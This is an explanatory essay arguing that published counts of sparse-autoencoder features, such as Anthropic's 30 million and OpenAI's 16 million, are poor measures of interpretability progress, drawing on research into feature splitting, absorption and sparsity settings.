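# Why counts of interpretable features are a poor measure of interpretability progress

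## What sparse autoencoders produce and what a feature count counts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts do. Ideally, a researcher could point to one part of a large language model, name the property of the text that activates it, and predict how switching it off would change the output. For several years, the main tool for finding such parts has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much simpler network that researchers train on the model's internal activity. An SAE produces a long list of units, which most papers call "features". The number of features has become a popular way to report progress, such as 16 million in OpenAI's GPT-4 and over 30 million in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

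Both numbers are correct counts of something. It takes some background to see of what.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes lists of numbers called activations. A researcher can treat each list as a vector with one dimension per entry. One such vector is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Another is in each layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, and its entries are called neurons. A neuron "fires" on a token when its value there is well away from zero.

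Researchers who tried to interpret neurons one at a time found early on that some neurons respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic paper that did much to popularize SAEs, gives two examples. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic, and knowing that one is active does not tell a researcher much.

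One proposed cause is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features, or properties of the input, than it has neurons. Each feature has a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. The directions overlap slightly, but this does little harm because few features occur at once. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), which announced a public collection of SAEs, relativity matters to a question about Einstein and eggs matter to a text about omelettes, but relativity has little to do with omelettes. If the hypothesis is right, a polysemantic neuron is one that takes part in many directions. The number of features would then have to be found empirically, because nobody could read it off a model's design.

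Superposition is more contested now than when the large feature counts were published. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire revisited Inception v1 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that the model's later layers looked incoherent because of flaws in its architecture and weak tools, and that with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Work on language models points in a similar direction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. They found a neuron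 contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, calls neurons sparse, concisely describable and predictable, but its sparsity figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes the sparsity claim, using the same kind of test on 23 open models. The test measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold.

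The unit researchers choose to interpret affects what they can count. A model's designers fix its number of neurons, so someone interpreting neurons can at most report what share of them make sense. Cammarata's best-known figure, for example, is that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, taken separately) have one main function. The number of SAE features has no such limit, and nearly all the large feature counts come from SAEs.

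### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rebuilds an activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned list. The version below is the one that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model of that year. Let x be the activation vector at one token, and let F be the number of directions on the list. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes one number for each direction:

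f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i), for i = 1, …, F

Here w_i is a vector of learned weights, b_i is a learned offset, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The second half, the decoder, puts the vector back together:

x̂ = b_dec + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_F(x) d_F

Each d_i is the direction that belongs to item i, b_dec is a learned constant vector, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights, offsets and directions to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a great many tokens:

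L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1(x) ‖d_1‖ + … + f_F(x) ‖d_F‖)

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up how strongly every item on the list is active. The researcher picks the constant λ, which sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Each f_i is multiplied by the length ‖d_i‖ because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking f_i and stretching d_i to compensate.

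The sparsity penalty keeps nearly every feature at zero on any token. The Sonnet SAEs had between 1 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Their reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. One feature, number 31,164,353 in the largest SAE, activates on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

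Papers often call each item an SAE learns a "feature", which makes it easy to assume that the model also represents it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) instead calls the learned items latents, so that readers do not confuse them with the conceptual features that supposedly make up the model's own representations. A latent may or may not match one of these features, and most problems with feature counts start when people ignore this distinction.

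Later designs change how an SAE achieves sparsity. The SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's work on GPT-4, keep only the k most active latents on each token and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty term. Google DeepMind's SAEs give each latent its own learned threshold and penalize the number of active latents directly. In all these designs, the researcher chooses F before training starts.

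The loss doesn't measure meaning, either. Templeton and colleagues call the objective a proxy for interpretability. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading its latents densely through the space, but it would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting", and its infinitely many latents would teach us nothing about the model.

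No practical SAE is that extreme, but even a modest experiment shows how widely the count can vary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the same layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents. Their criteria for a decomposition that is useful for understanding a network do not include the number of latents. The criteria are that people can interpret when each latent is active, that they can interpret its downstream effects in a way that fits the first interpretation, and that the latents together explain a significant portion of what the layer does.

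### Five numbers with one name

A reported "number of features" might be the dictionary size, the number of alive latents (those that ever fire on a large sample of text), the number of latents with a written label, or the number that have passed some test of interpretability. It might also be the number of distinct concepts, which is what most readers will take it to mean. These counts normally get smaller in the order listed. Claude 3 Sonnet is a good example because Templeton and colleagues published more of the figures than an announcement usually contains.

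All three SAEs were trained on the same layer, and a latent counted as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two before it.

| SAE | Dictionary size | Dead latents | Alive latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "1M" | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| "4M" | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| "34M" | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

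The dictionary sizes are 2^20, 2^22 and 2^25, powers of two that engineers favor because they suit the hardware. An actual count of the features in a language model would be unlikely to equal a power of two exactly. The numbers of alive latents, by contrast, are measurements. Templeton and colleagues write that the largest SAE has only about 12 million alive features. The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest and has about 11 times as many alive latents.

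Even the second number depends on the test sample and, to a greater extent, on the training technique. A latent that fires once in a hundred million tokens would most likely be counted as dead in a 10-million-token test. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents died when they took no precautions. When they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reduce the remaining error, only 7 percent of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE died. That leaves about 15 million alive by the same 10-million-token test. Anthropic's dictionary for Sonnet is about twice the size of OpenAI's for GPT-4, but OpenAI's has roughly a quarter more live latents. Which laboratory found more features therefore depends on which number one uses, and the likeliest reason for the discrepancy is how the two groups trained their SAEs, not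 a difference between the two models.

A language model can label a latent by reading passages on which the latent fires. Each label costs money, so the number of labelled latents mostly measures how much labelling someone paid for. That number cannot sensibly exceed the number of alive latents, because there are no passages to read for a dead one. Templeton and colleagues used automatic labels for Sonnet to explore particular regions of the dictionary and to search for particular concepts, but they don't report how many latents were labelled in total.

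There is less evidence about how many latents are interpretable than the headline suggests. The main quantitative test compared 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, wrote an explanation of each unit and then used it to predict when the unit would fire on new text. The latents scored significantly better on average. The authors also inspected 50 of each by hand and reached the same conclusion. They do not state which of the three SAEs the 100 latents came from, though the surrounding discussion is about the smallest.

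A random sample of 100 latents is usually enough to estimate the share of a dictionary that passes a test to within about ten percentage points, whether the dictionary holds a million latents or a billion. But the researchers were asking whether latents are easier to interpret than neurons, so they compared averages. That comparison doesn't provide a share that can be multiplied by 12 million to get a number of interpretable features.

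The number of distinct concepts is even harder to determine. A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest Sonnet SAE corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The loss doesn't determine whether those are eleven features or one feature and some of its details. Templeton and colleagues write that they have no estimate of how many features exist or of how they would know they had found them all, and they question whether that is even the right frame. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short.

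So for Sonnet the first number is 33,554,432, the second is about 12 million, and the other three are unknown.

### How laboratories have used the numbers

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the world should speed up interpretability research before AI systems become much more powerful. He wrote that Anthropic had been "able to find over 30 million features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, and described "finding and identifying" them as a significant step forward.

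Among the published figures, the dictionary size fits Amodei's 30 million. The three Sonnet SAEs have about 15.5 million alive latents in total, even if overlaps are ignored. Unless Amodei had unpublished results in mind, well over half of the 30 million never fired in the test sample, and "identifying" is too strong a word for those.

He immediately added that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so Anthropic had found only a small fraction. By his figures, that fraction is at most 3 percent, or about 1.2 percent if only alive latents are counted. But the billion is his belief, and the essay gives no derivation for it. Other laboratories have guessed differently. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that a language model can probably detect "millions or even billions" of features. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) put the number needed to map a frontier model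 fully at perhaps "billions or trillions". Guesses that range from millions to trillions are little help in judging how much of the work is done.

Later in the essay, Amodei does use the count as a measure of progress. He argues that even a one- or two-year lead over China could give interpretability time to mature, and as support he notes that researchers can now identify millions of concepts inside a model, which they could not do a year earlier. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, a sheet for companies thinking of using its models, makes a similar claim more loosely, reporting "many millions of features that are represented inside Claude 3 Sonnet". "Many millions" is right as a count of alive latents, but by describing them as "represented inside" the model, the sheet treats latents as features without saying so.

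In the subtitle of its announcement of the paper by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI claimed to have found "16 million oft-interpretable patterns" in GPT-4. "Oft" is an honest but vague qualifier. Later in the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that many of the features were still hard to interpret, that many fired with no clear pattern, and that the researchers had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. The 16 million is the size of the dictionary, but a reader who stops at the subtitle may take it as a count of interpretable features.

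Nearly two months later, Google DeepMind also reported more than 30 million learned features, "though many features likely overlap". This total came from Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer and sublayer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and it averages about 75,000 latents per SAE. It is hardly comparable to Amodei's 30 million, which came from one location in one model. Google DeepMind's total is a sum over hundreds of locations in two models, and a concept that persists from layer to layer may well be counted once in each.

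Google DeepMind has partly moved away from reporting feature counts. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), its December 2025 announcement of SAEs and related tools for the whole Gemma 3 family, contains no feature count. Its headline figures are about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. These also measure what went into the project, but they are unlikely to be mistaken for counts of concepts. The company's product page, *Gemma Scope*, still says that the tools split Gemma into "millions of individual components known as features", each "essentially a detector" for a specific concept. In the technical paper for Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues introduce the word "latents" to distinguish these components from the model's own concepts, though they still use "features" in places. They also note that the field has no consensus on a reliable measure of the quality of an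 SAE or its latents.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* treats the size of an SAE's dictionary as a setting to choose according to the job. It offers four SAEs for each site in every layer, two with about 16,000 latents and two with about 262,000. It recommends the wider ones to most people who want to find features connected with some behavior. For tracing circuits, the chains of latents that lead to an output, it suggests the narrower width of the companion tools when compute is a concern. It also mentions that the team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

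### Why a rising count looks like progress

It can seem obvious that 34 million features are better than one million, and that the field was getting somewhere when it went from a few thousand in 2023 to tens of millions in 2024. The inference needs several further assumptions, though. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Each new latent is a further thing that the model represents.
2. People who call a latent interpretable apply a fixed and sound standard.
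3. The number would be low if the network had learned nothing worth finding.
4. A larger number means that researchers can account for more of the model.
5. Accounting for more of the model lets people do more with it.

A rising count is good evidence of progress if all five hold, but if any one fails, the count can rise without any gain in understanding. The following sections test them in this order.

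At least some of the latents that a larger dictionary adds are new. The two larger Sonnet SAEs, for example, contain a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. Other added latents, such as the eleven for San Francisco, subdivide a concept that a smaller dictionary already covered. A total count doesn't separate the two kinds. The laboratories also tested whether their latents were interpretable by at least three different standards. Anthropic had a language model predict how strongly a latent would fire, OpenAI's main test used simple word patterns with wildcards, and Google DeepMind had a model sort passages into those that activate a latent and those that don't.

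The third premise is the one people most often leave unstated. Templeton and colleagues compared latents with neurons from the same trained model. This comparison is a sensible check on whether SAEs improve on neurons, but it cannot show how many interpretable-looking latents an SAE would produce from a network that had learned nothing.

Gao and colleagues found that four measures of SAE quality generally improve as the number of latents grows. One of these is how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activations. They also warn against comparing reconstruction error between dictionaries of different sizes, because a larger dictionary makes low error easier to reach.

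Amodei himself raises the question behind the fifth premise. He imagines that researchers know all the concepts and circuits in a model and have them well organized, then asks, "So what?" He answers that a gap remains between the theory and its practical value, and that Anthropic has begun trying to close it, for instance with exercises in which one team plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it. Success was judged by whether a team found the flaw, and several did, some with help from interpretability tools.

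## How dictionary size and sparsity settings change the number of features

Researchers set the dictionary size before training, so they can make the number of latents as large as their hardware allows. The first of the five assumptions above, that each new latent is a further thing the model represents, therefore depends on what the extra latents represent when a larger dictionary is trained on the same layer of the same model. In Claude 3 Sonnet, some represented new concepts and others represented parts of concepts already in the smaller dictionary. A larger dictionary can also make some of the older latents less accurate.

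### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" when they compared dictionaries of different sizes for one small language model. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller dictionary. The narrower latents divide up the text on which the broad latent fired, and their directions are close to its direction.

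Their clearest example involves base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent fires on all base64 text. In one of 4,096, three latents cover about the same text, and in one of 16,384 there are many more. Of the three latents in the 4,096 dictionary, one responds more to letters and another to digits. The third seemed at first to have no pattern, but it responded strongly to the string "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. This led the researchers to work out that it fires on base64 that decodes to ordinary text characters, a distinction they had not been looking for.

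Splitting can therefore be informative, and the narrower latents often differ in their effects as well as in what activates them. For example, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose raises the odds of generic continuations such as "denominator", while a narrower one for machine learning text favors "dataset" and "classifier". But a dictionary of 512 latents is already enough to show that the model recognizes base64, and the two extra base64 latents at 4,096 don't mean that it recognizes two more things. The same goes for the eleven "San Francisco" latents in Sonnet's largest dictionary.

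It is hard to correct the count by tracing each narrow latent back to its ancestor and counting only ancestors, because latents both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next. Bricken and colleagues found this when they tried to draw such family trees. They linked two latents when their activations had a cosine similarity above about 0.4 on the tokens where one of them fired. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular ones.)

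The sparsity penalty encourages SAEs to split general features into more specific ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses punctuation as an example. An SAE with a large enough dictionary can learn separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, and build the general "punctuation mark" direction into each. Representing a comma then takes one active latent instead of two. The dictionary has more latents, but it no longer has one for punctuation in general, a feature the model itself may well use.

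### What doubling a dictionary adds

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed SAE stitching, a way to tell new latents from repeated ones. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and changed only the dictionary size. In the table, L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and the error is the mean squared distance between the real activations and the reconstruction.

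| Dictionary size | L0 | Reconstruction error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest and 58 percent less error. The first doubling of dictionary size reduces the error by 18 percent. The last reduces it by only 6 percent, although it adds 64 times as many latents as the first.

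To see what doubling the dictionary adds, the researchers matched each latent in the 1,536-latent dictionary to the latent in the 768-latent dictionary with the most similar direction. They then inserted the larger dictionary's latent into the smaller SAE, without changing anything else, and measured the error again. The error should fall if the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and rise if it repeats something, because the stitched SAE then adds nearly the same direction twice.

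In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, the first write-up of the experiment, Bussmann and Leask report 657 "novel latents", whose best match had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or less. Of these, 628 reduced the error. The other 879 latents, which they call "reconstruction latents", had a closer match, and 598 of them increased the error. Inserting all 657 novel latents together reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10 percent.

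One example of a novel latent is the one for the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of only 0.35 and fires on words like "suggest" and "note". Both SAEs' errors rise on text where the "make sure" latent fires, but the smaller SAE's error rises about twice as much. Weekdays are an example of repetition. The 768-latent dictionary has one latent for all of them, while the 49,152-latent dictionary has separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on.

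When the researchers replaced older latents with the reconstruction latents that resembled them, L0 usually fell. A larger dictionary represents what the smaller one already captured with fewer active latents per token, which the sparsity penalty favors. Some reconstruction latents resemble several older ones at once, as if "blue" and "square" had been combined into "blue square".

When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size, 94 percent of latents had a match above 0.7, so differences between training runs alone don't explain this much disagreement, at least in this setting.

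Larger dictionaries contain new features but also repeat some from smaller dictionaries. The proportion is less clear. Bussmann and colleagues cite this work as showing that only a third of the latents are novel after a doubling, and the share is about 35 percent in the first write-up. The published counts for this pair give 43 percent (657 of 1,536).

Any of these figures can make the extra latents look worse than they are, because each is a share of the whole larger dictionary, not of the increase. Going from 768 to 1,536 latents adds 768. If 657 of the 1,536 are novel, and the larger dictionary still covers everything the smaller one did, the other 879 cover roughly what 768 covered before. Repetition then accounts for only about 111 of the 768 added latents. If one-third of the larger dictionary were novel, repetition would account for about a third of the increase.

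The number of new latents also depends on the threshold. Bussmann and Leask write that they chose 0.7 "somewhat arbitrarily", as the point where most latents switch from reducing the error to increasing it. For two of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, the switch came at about 0.4. Even in GPT-2, 281 latents above the threshold reduced the error. Counting every latent that reduced the error as new would give 909 new latents instead of 657.

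Bussmann and Leask also approximated a count without duplicates. They started from the 768-latent dictionary, went through the larger ones in order of size, and kept only latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent already collected. They had 1,425 latents after the 1,536-latent dictionary, 10,485 after the 12,288-latent one, and about 40,200 after the 49,152-latent one. The last total is about 82 percent of that dictionary's size, which suggests that repetition inflates the count only moderately.

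But this procedure is lenient because it compares each candidate only with the existing collection, not with other candidates from the same dictionary. Seven day-of-the-week latents that each fell just below 0.7 would therefore all enter the collection as new. The collection of 40,200 reconstructs activations better than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304. The authors warn that this comparison isn't quite fair, since their stitched dictionaries use many more latents per token (about 110 compared with 44 in one case).

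These results all come from small models. Leask and colleagues did not test dictionaries as large as Sonnet's, and the proportions vary with dictionary size and threshold even within GPT-2, so they can't reliably be applied to Sonnet's 12 million alive latents. One reason to expect real additions at that scale is that Templeton and colleagues' larger dictionaries consistently had latents for rarer chemical elements, cities, animals and foods.

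### Feature absorption

With splitting, every latent can still be accurate about its own narrow topic. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse outcome, feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on particular cases because a more specific latent fires on them instead. For instance, a latent may fire on nearly every word that starts with S but not on "short", which has its own latent.

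Absorption occurs because it lowers the loss defined in the previous section. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that both are present at strength 1. If an SAE fires a latent for each, the sparsity penalty is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. The SAE could instead point the "short" latent along the sum of the two directions, which has length √2, and fire that latent alone. The reconstruction is identical and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The combined direction never adds "starts with S" wrongly, because the word "short" always starts with S. Absorption lowers the penalty in the same way whenever one feature implies another, as "corgi" implies "dog".

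Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature perfectly. The second run differed only in that feature 1 never occurred without feature 0. The latent for feature 0 then stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of both features. Both runs had as many latents as true features, so the count can be correct even when the latents are wrong.

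"A is for Absorption" looked for absorption in real models using a property anyone can check, the first letter of a word. Gemma 2 2B can name this letter when the prompt includes a few worked examples. For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the property directly from the model's activations, and then looked for the SAE latent that best matched the probe. No SAE did as well as the probes.

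In one SAE of about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of S-words on which the latent fires, and 1 is perfect.) Latent 6510 doesn't fire on "short", but latent 1085 does. Latent 1085 is only about a fifth as well aligned with the S probe, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it supplies a similar amount of the S direction.

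To check whether the model relies on the S component of latent 1085, the researchers set the latent to zero. This damaged the model's answer about "short" far more than removing any other latent did. When they removed the S component from latent 1085 before repeating the test, the effect was no longer significant. The model's answer therefore depended on information that "short" starts with S, carried by a latent that anyone would label "short".

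People usually label a latent by reading passages on which it fires. Every such passage for latent 6510 may contain a word starting with S, so "starts with S" looks like a perfect label even though the latent doesn't fire on "short". Missed cases hardly matter for spelling, but they would matter a good deal if someone relied on a latent labelled "deception" to catch every case.

Chanin and colleagues also define an absorption rate. They collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fire. A word counts as absorbed if a different latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, affects the answer much more than any other latent does. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. It probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases where several latents jointly produce the effect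 or where the main latent fires only weakly.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents than in those of about 16,000, and higher when fewer latents were active per token.

Bussmann and colleagues show the effect of dictionary size in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fires on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily", because "Lily" now has its own latent. Comparing the two counts would show the added latents but not that the latent for female words had stopped covering "Lily".

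### The sparsity setting

Researchers also choose, directly or through a penalty, how many latents fire per token (the L0). Papers often treat this as a trade-off in which a lower L0 gives cleaner latents but a worse reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with a higher or lower L0 learns the wrong latents.

Their simplest experiment has five artificial features, each present 40 percent of the time, so two are present on average. The first tends to occur together with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each picked up a component of the first. When the first feature instead tended to occur without the others, their latents picked up a negative component of it. By the same logic, a latent for French poetry might contain a small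 negative component of a Harry Potter feature, since the two topics rarely appear together.

In a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the researchers trained an SAE with an L0 of 5, and its reconstruction error was 2.73. They also built an SAE by hand from the 50 correct directions. When restricted to the same L0, it had an error of 4.88, so choosing between the two by reconstruction error would favor the incorrect one. Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents, but many latents remained correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent.

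The SAEs in each of these comparisons have the same dictionary size and therefore the same feature count. A report of "50 features" would be true of both the SAE that found all 50 and the one that blended them.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how much a dictionary's directions overlap, reasoning that mixed latents resemble one another more. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers limited to a few latents performed best at about the same L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low.

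The figure of 200 is less certain than the general point. The authors recommend their overlap measure mainly for ruling out bad values, because the curve for Gemma is nearly flat over a wide range. They also suspect that a single L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. In the earlier first-letter experiments, the cleanest letter latents in Gemma Scope appeared at lower values, with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, and further variation between letters. The best L0 probably depends on which concepts a researcher is looking for. The GPT-2 dictionaries in the stitching experiment had an L0 between 35 and 44, so if that was too low for GPT-2, some of their "novel" latents may be mixtures.

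### Nested and hierarchical dictionaries

Since splitting and absorption both arise when general and specific concepts compete for the same few active places, several groups have tried to give general concepts a protected position. Bussmann and colleagues do this with the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. They order the latents and choose a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, where mₙ is the whole dictionary. Apart from an extra term that discourages dead latents, the loss is:

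L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents alone. Suppose the latent for female words is among the first m₁ and the latent for "Lily" comes later. The first reconstruction can't use the "Lily" latent, so training encourages the latent for female words to keep firing on "Lily".

On artificial data with a known hierarchy, the Matryoshka SAE recovered the general features, while a standard SAE of the same size showed absorption. On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 latents active per token, the Matryoshka SAE had much lower absorption and blended separate concepts less, but its reconstruction was slightly worse. As the dictionary grew, its results on practical tasks often improved or held steady, while those of other designs got worse. This is good evidence that absorption comes partly from the training objective and is not an unavoidable result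 of size. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. Each top-level latent has its own set of 16 or 64 sublatents, which can fire only when their parent does. For example, one top-level latent for marriage has sublatents for divorce and engagement. On a first-letter test from the benchmark suite SAEBench, this design showed less absorption than a standard SAE, and absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got larger.

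They also tested for a kind of duplication unrelated to size, in which an SAE has separate latents for the same thing in different languages, such as an English period and a French one. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active latents at the end of each version. The hierarchical SAE was a modest improvement, with English and French sharing about 3.8 of the eight on average, compared with about 3.1 in the standard SAE.

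The hierarchical design also shows how much a feature count depends on what is counted as a feature. One of these SAEs has about 16,000 top-level latents with 16 sublatents each, so including the sublatents raises its count from about 16,000 to more than 270,000.

Counting families of latents instead of single latents requires a reliable test of which latents belong together. The usual test treats one latent as the parent of another if it fires nearly every time the other does. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test often pairs latents with unrelated meanings. In one case, the "parent" fires mainly on expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", while the "child" fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". They were paired because the time latent was very weakly active on those words, and the test counts any activation, however weak. Another latent has no discernible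 meaning but fires on 20 percent of tokens, so the test treats it as the parent of many others.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the parent's direction must also help reconstruct the child's concept. They train an SAE that uses both conditions to arrange its latents in a tree. It found many more coherent parent-child pairs than earlier designs did, and it performed at least as well on splitting and absorption.

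## Whether a model has a true number of features

If a model had a definite number of features, published counts would be estimates of that number, and better SAEs would bring them closer to it. Splitting, absorption and a badly chosen L0 would be ordinary measurement errors. According to Leask and colleagues, a definite number would require a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique (no different set does the job equally well), complete (it leaves out nothing necessary) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

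The stitching experiment tested whether the dictionaries were complete, and the smaller ones were not. But even a complete set of features has no definite count if the features aren't atomic, meaning they can be broken down further, because a longer or shorter list could carry the same information. And if the set isn't unique, two laboratories could report the same number after finding largely different features.

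### Composed latents

Suppose a network represents the color and shape of an object, and there are three colors and three shapes. An SAE can cover every case with six latents, one per color and one per shape, so a blue square activates two. It can also use nine latents, one per combination, so a blue square activates only one. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the sparsity penalty is lower with nine latents, even though the network represents only six properties.

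An SAE can give a latent to each attribute value or to each combination of values, and the difference in the number of latents grows quickly with the number of attributes. With three attributes of ten values each, the first approach needs 30 latents and the second needs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. An SAE that combines only two of the attributes needs 100 + 10 = 110. All three dictionaries carry the same information, and people would judge all three interpretable, since "small blue square" is as clear a label as "blue".

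An SAE can miss a feature even when its dictionary is the right size, because it may use a latent for a combination of features. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, imagines a layer with two common features that often occur together and a rare third one. An SAE with three latents may learn the first feature alone, the second alone, and the two together, because this lowers the sparsity penalty more than ignoring the rare feature raises the reconstruction error. The number of latents then matches the number of features, but the rare feature is missing. A larger dictionary might not help, because if the two common features occur together in varying proportions, the extra latents may go to different mixtures of them.

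Till thinks this explains much of feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for "the" in different kinds of text and suggested that the true features might be even finer, which would make the true number larger than the counts so far. Till suggests instead that the model has one feature for "the" and one for each topic, and that the SAE's latents combine the two. In that case, the true number could be much smaller.

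Leask and colleagues tested for composition with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 "meta-latents" to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE as a sum of a few meta-latents. It used an average of about four meta-latents per direction and explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions. For example, it split the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

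Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so a small SAE finds many of them directly.

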